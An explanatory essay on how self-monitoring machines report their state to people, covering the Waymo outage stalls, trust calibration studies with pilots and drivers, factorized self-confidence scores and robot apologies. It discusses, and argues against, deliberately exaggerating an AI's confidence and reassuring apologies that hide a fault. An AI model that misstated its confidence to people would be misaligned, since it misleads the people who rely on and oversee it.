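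Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, because Waymo had hours of evidence that signals were out but left its cars in service until the queue was already long. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the delay was partly due to the electricity company's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that governments need to regulate how companies use remote help.

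Some robotaxis also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, staff might then have to free particular cars before others, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent. If car A is waiting for B to move and B is waiting for C, an operator who answers calls in order of arrival may deal with A and B first, though neither can move until C does.

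#### One fact for the whole fleet

Hundreds of cars were sending requests about the same problem, and one shared fact, that the power was out in the area, would have resolved much of it for all of them. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its product manager said that cars there no longer need to contact remote staff about dark traffic lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The company has also set up an alert for sudden increases in such requests, a runtime monitor for the whole fleet that can detect a pattern no single car could.

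Hiring more staff would also help, but a team large enough for the worst hour of the year would have little to do the rest of the time. Sharing one fact is cheaper, and it is a good practical example of what Deroy and colleagues recommend.

The change does remove a check. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive off when the officer wants it to wait. Whether the change makes the cars safer overall depends on how often remote workers used to answer "no", which Waymo hasn't published. If they did so once in 10,000 requests, the checks did little except hold up traffic, but if they did so once in 50, dropping the checks could be dangerous and the cars should still ask when they detect a person in the road.

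The city's fire and emergency departments wanted to share information too, and asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices. At a public hearing in March 2026, the company's representative wouldn't commit to this. From July, a state law required a human to answer emergency services within 30 seconds. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that Waymo was withholding the number of stalled cars. The company released the figure three weeks later.

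The new label covers only the kind of emergency that prompted it. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and Waymo cars again stopped in junctions and in the middle of roads. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city at about 11 am, after several cars had already blocked traffic.

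## Do people trust machines that report their own state, and are they right to?

Machines that monitor themselves often report their state to a person. A car shows a yellow alert, a robot stops and waits for help, or a program prints a confidence score next to its advice. The person may ignore a correct warning or relax because of false reassurance.

Many researchers treat higher trust as the aim. In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues argued that a car can increase drivers' trust by displaying how it interprets the situation. The head of the Munich robot project likewise counted users' growing confidence as a benefit. But a driver who trusts the car more is in greater danger if it misreads a junction.

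### Reliance should follow ability

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. The two usually go together, but a pilot who trusts the autopilot may have no time to switch it on, and a driver who is very confident in her own skills may do the steering herself even in a car she trusts.

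People sometimes trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

| | The machine would do the job well | The machine would do the job badly |
|---|---|---|
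| The person relies on it | Good result | Over-reliance: a driver reads a message while the car steers into fog |
| The person doesn't rely on it | Under-reliance: a worker injures his back lifting a part that the robot could have lifted | Good result |

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) shows how to measure over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI system's advice. Both measures use only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person doesn't switch to. A display that makes people follow all advice more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

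Knowing how reliable a machine is on average doesn't solve this. Suppose a robot would do 80 of 100 jobs well. A supervisor who gives it every job makes 20 mistakes, all from over-relying on it. If she instead matches her reliance to its record and gives it 80 jobs chosen at random, she makes 32 mistakes on average, because she over-relies on it 16 times and needlessly does another 16 jobs herself.

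To do better, she needs to know which jobs the robot will fail. Lee and See therefore wanted people to judge how far to trust each of a machine's functions, and to adjust that trust as the machine's ability changes from moment to moment. A machine that reports its confidence case by case could make such trust possible.

### Pilots and drivers who can see the machine's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such reports on pilots. Ice can stall either an aircraft's wing or its tail, and the recovery for one can make the other worse. A neural-network aid helped the pilots detect icing and respond to it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half received continual updates on its confidence.

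In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues studied 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Some drivers had a seven-step scale showing how well the car could currently cope. *Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study, also gave drivers a display with several levels of uncertainty.

| Study | Effect on trust | Effect on reliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | More precise estimate of the aid's accuracy | More likely to reverse a response that wasn't working | Fewer stalls |
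| Helldin and colleagues | Lower trust | Less time looking at the road | Faster takeover when needed |
| *Automation Transparency* | Better calibrated trust | Gaze adjusted to the level of uncertainty | Safer takeovers, but a higher workload |

The study of pilots is especially useful because it measured stalls as well as opinions, and its participants were experts. But pilots who fly 28 approaches in an icing experiment expect ice, and might respond more slowly on an ordinary flight.

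The drivers in Helldin's experiment trusted the car less but looked away from the road more. They may have been relying on the scale to tell them when to look up. Relying on it was safe in the experiment because the scale responded to the snow. If a car's monitor missed the danger, as Tesla's did in fog and glare, drivers who depended on the display might be worse off than drivers who had never had one.

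In another simulator experiment, a simple uncertainty symbol gave drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed. Those drivers also understood the car's fallibility better, but they rated their trust in it higher. Trust fell in one experiment and rose in the other, but drivers coped better with failures in both, so a trust rating is a poor measure of whether a display works.

More information isn't always better either. The display in *Automation Transparency* made it harder for drivers to do other things, and the freedom to do other things is one of the main reasons to own a self-driving car. A review by DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, found that the most detailed displays did not always produce the best results.

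Some studies can't show whether a display is safe because the participants never have to take control of the car. In a study by Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), 50 people watched driving videos twice a day for three days, with graphics showing the car's uncertainty about pedestrians and other vehicles. The researchers measured perceived safety, trust and mental workload. This is a reasonable way to study how opinions develop over several days, but it can't measure whether the graphics help people take over in time.

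### Weaker results with AI advisers

Many recent experiments use AI advice on a screen instead of a simulated cockpit or car, and their results are mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who could see the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a display should achieve. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with AI systems, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

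Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of the answers right by themselves and 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction. When they also read an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

The researchers had told these participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If it was equally accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by copying every answer, so under-reliance was the bigger problem. A confidence score might not have helped much, because someone with a 37% chance of being right should follow the AI whenever its chance is higher. A score that varied between 50% and 95%, for example, would never change the best choice. The pilots had more use for confidence information,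 because when the aid was unsure they could watch how the aircraft responded and change their recovery.

Vague expressions of doubt seem to do little good. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. Such wording just moves people from the top row of the table of errors to the bottom row, whether the AI is right or wrong.

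An AI's confidence can also affect people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the effect could last after the AI was no longer involved. An overconfident machine may therefore weaken the judgement of the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

#### What people learn by watching

People give more weight to what a machine does than to what it reports about itself. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), some participants said that watching a robot try a task at least once would also help them judge whether it could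 do the task reliably. Others wanted to know how difficult the task was or how the surroundings might affect the robot.

Watching a machine work is a sensible way to learn about its common failures, but not its rare ones. If a robot fails once in 1,000 jobs, a person who watches 500 jobs has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure at all. A good self-report would be most valuable for these rare failures, because the person's own experience makes the robot seem more reliable than it is.

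Reliable machines also make people less watchful. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who only had to monitor an automated system noticed almost all of its failures. People with other tasks noticed fewer, even when they were experienced pilots. In one study, participants were much better at detecting failures of the automation after they had taken over the monitoring of simulated engine instruments for ten minutes. Such practice might help drivers too, and it doesn't require the machine to detect its own mistakes.

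### Separate scores for separate doubts

A single confidence score doesn't show why a machine is unsure. A robot may report 60% confidence because its job is difficult or because its map is old. In the first case the supervisor should perhaps postpone the job, and in the second she should replace the map.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide the machine's assessment of itself into five scores, an approach they call factorized machine self-confidence:

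- **User intent:** has the software understood what the person wants?
- **Model quality:** do its predictions match what it observes?
- **Solver quality:** is its method of planning good enough for this problem?
- **Expected outcome:** how good are the likely results, even with a good plan?
- **Experience:** how well have similar jobs gone before?

Their example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. Sensors along the roads give an uncertain estimate of where the gang is. A supervisor who doesn't understand the truck's software in detail decides whether to let the truck set off. She could give the software more time to plan if the solver score is low, or delay the delivery if the expected outcome is poor.

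The scores depend on how far the predicted results exceed or fall short of a standard that a person has set. A simplified version of the expected-outcome score works like this. The software simulates the trip many times. U is the average number of minutes by which the truck beats its deadline, counting late trips as zero, and L is the average number by which it misses the deadline, counting early trips as zero. Then

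score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score is 1 if every trip is early and −1 if every trip is late.

Suppose the deadline is 30 minutes and the software simulates 100 trips. The truck arrives five minutes early in 80 of them and four minutes late in 15. The gang catches it in the other five, and the owner counts each of those as 60 minutes late whatever the deadline. U is 80 × 5 / 100 = 4 minutes, and L is (15 × 4 + 5 × 60) / 100 = 3.6 minutes.

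| Simulation | U | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute deadline | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.05 |
| 35-minute deadline | 8.15 | 3.00 | 0.46 |
| 30-minute deadline, gang missing from the model | 4.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The truck is on time in 80% of the trips in the top row, but its score is close to zero because the robberies are so costly. A supervisor who saw only "80% likely to succeed" would miss this. The score also depends on the standard, as the middle row shows, so she needs to know what deadline the software assumed.

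In the bottom row, the software's model assumes the gang has left town, so it predicts that the five robbed trips will arrive early. The real danger hasn't changed, but the score is now 0.75, and the supervisor would probably send the truck.

The model-quality score should reveal this error, because it compares predictions with observations. But another common-cause failure can hide it. If the truck's model is wrong because the road sensors are broken, the software will predict no gang and observe no gang, and both scores will look good. Israelsen and colleagues explain in detail how to calculate only two of the five scores, expected outcome and solver quality, and describe the other three, including model quality, as much harder to compute.

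Nicholas Conlon, Daniel Szafir and Nisar Ahmed tested reports of this kind on people in 2022. In their online experiment, participants guided a robot across a grid and could switch between steering it themselves and letting it drive. A report before the task brought their reliance closer to the robot's real ability and improved performance, but raised their stated trust only slightly, so asking participants only about trust would not have revealed most of the benefit. A grid is very simple to model, and a robot on a real street would probably give less accurate reports.

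### When the self-assessment is wrong

In another experiment on an icing aid, Sarter and colleagues found that accurate information helped pilots, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots without an aid. If, for example, an accurate report raises the chance of a good recovery by 10 percentage points and an inaccurate one lowers it by 30, the aid improves the overall chance only if more than three quarters of its reports are accurate.

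The harm was greatest when the icing was unfamiliar and when the aid gave pilots commands instead of describing the aircraft's condition. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can compare it with how the aircraft is handling, but a command gives her less to check. Robots could likewise report "camera view blocked" as well as "take over now". A command may still be better in an emergency that leaves no time to check.

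When machines describe their confidence in words, their statements are also often poorly calibrated and "may actively mislead users", according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The paper proposes testing whether people judge an AI agent better when they see its reliability figures from tests instead of its own statements.

One argument for deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence comes from an earlier experiment, described in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. Exaggeration could plausibly help when people give good advice too little weight, as they seem to have done in the 37% experiment.

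But exaggeration is a risky way to correct under-reliance because it also makes wrong answers more persuasive. If the machine controls a vehicle, one wrong answer that the driver believes may be enough to cause a crash. People who notice the errors may ignore the machine when it is right. It would be safer to show people how often they and the machine have each been right.

### Does a machine that seems aware earn more trust?

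The European call claims that people's acceptance of machines as partners depends on ascribing awareness and understanding to them. In 2025, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming tested a similar idea. They asked 410 people to rate how far a large language model had consciousness, intelligence and other mental states. The participants then made a series of decisions, and could revise each one after receiving the model's advice.

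The researchers found strong evidence against the idea that people who attribute more consciousness to the model take more of its advice. People who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took less of its advice, while those who considered it more intelligent took more. This counts against the part of the claim about awareness, but the part about understanding may be right.

The experiment measured what people did with advice, which makes it more informative than a trust questionnaire. But it only found correlations. People who had received good advice from such models before may have both considered them intelligent and followed their advice. The participants were also reading text, and might react differently to a robot that moves around them.

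#### Robots that think aloud

In a 2021 experiment, Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella gave a humanoid robot audible "inner speech" and had it lay a table with a person. If the person asked it to put a napkin somewhere that broke the rules of etiquette, the robot talked through the conflict before acting. Pipitone and Chella reported that the robot completed more tasks with inner speech than without it.

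With other colleagues, they also gave people questionnaires before and after working with the talking robot. In the preliminary results, people trusted the robot more afterwards and found it more humanlike. But people may trust any robot more after an hour with it, so the increase doesn't show that the inner speech was responsible. To test that, researchers need to compare these people with others who did the same task with a silent robot.

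Inner speech can be informative, as when a robot says "I can't tell whether this is the fork or the spoon" and gives its partner a reason to check. But people may also trust the robot more just because it has a voice and appears to have thoughts. Lee and See warned that a computer designed as a conversational partner could create false expectations, and recommended evaluating humanlike features carefully. They cited several cases in which superficial details affected trust. For instance, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

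#### After a robot makes a mistake

Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, had 39 participants work in virtual reality with a collaborative robot, or cobot, a type of robot that works close to people in factories. The cobot made mistakes of different severity, and sometimes explained what had gone wrong and what would happen next.

The failures reduced participants' trust and their sense of autonomy, the feeling that they were acting by their own choice. A more severe failure reduced trust further, but not autonomy. The explanations partly restored both. Glawe and colleagues regard autonomy as important for workers' motivation and well-being, so an explanation may be worth giving even if it does not affect safety.

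The kind of information a machine displays also affects people's sense of autonomy. Glawe and colleagues describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a delivery robot displayed its intended path or the path it expected a pedestrian to take. People felt more in control when they saw the robot's path and less in control when they saw their own, perhaps because the robot seemed to be directing them. The robot's path is also more useful to pedestrians because they already know where they are going.

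A robot's facial expressions and sounds have a more limited effect on trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on tasks like those on a construction site. Trust rose quickly when the robot succeeded and fell sharply when it failed. The robot's expressions repaired some of the lost trust, and people felt better about the interaction, but their belief in the robot's reliability recovered only partly. The paper suggests that a robot that gathers information should also show evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace and a confidence score, so that people can check its answer.

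#### Cues that inform and cues that only reassure

All these cues can raise trust without improving the machine. The gains in trust after a failure don't show that the robot had become less likely to fail again, and the 54 people who preferred robots that admitted their mistakes were rating a scripted performance. If a failure is a sign that something has broken, people should trust the robot less afterwards, and an apology that restores their trust is harmful.

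Suppose a cobot normally drops one in 100 heavy parts, but a leak in its gripper has raised this to one in five. After each drop, it could apologise and promise to be more careful. Or it could report that its grip pressure is low and that it will refuse parts over two kilograms until somebody repairs it. A worker might find the two messages equally reassuring, and after the apology he may go back to standing under heavy parts. From the pressure report, he would learn which parts the cobot can still lift safely.

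Defenders of self-reporting can reply that honest, calibrated reports improve how people rely on machines. The pilots' fewer stalls and the better performance on the grid support this claim. In both cases, the reports varied with the machine's real ability. The evidence for inner speech and apologies is weaker because it consists mainly of ratings.

A simple experiment could separate the effect of the information in a robot's reports from the effect of the reassurance they give. One group would work with a robot that voices doubt when its confidence is low, and another with a robot that voices doubt equally often but at random. If the two groups trust their robots equally, the trust probably comes from hearing doubt voiced, whether or not it is accurate. If the first group also steps in at the right moments more often, the reports are helping people decide when to intervene.
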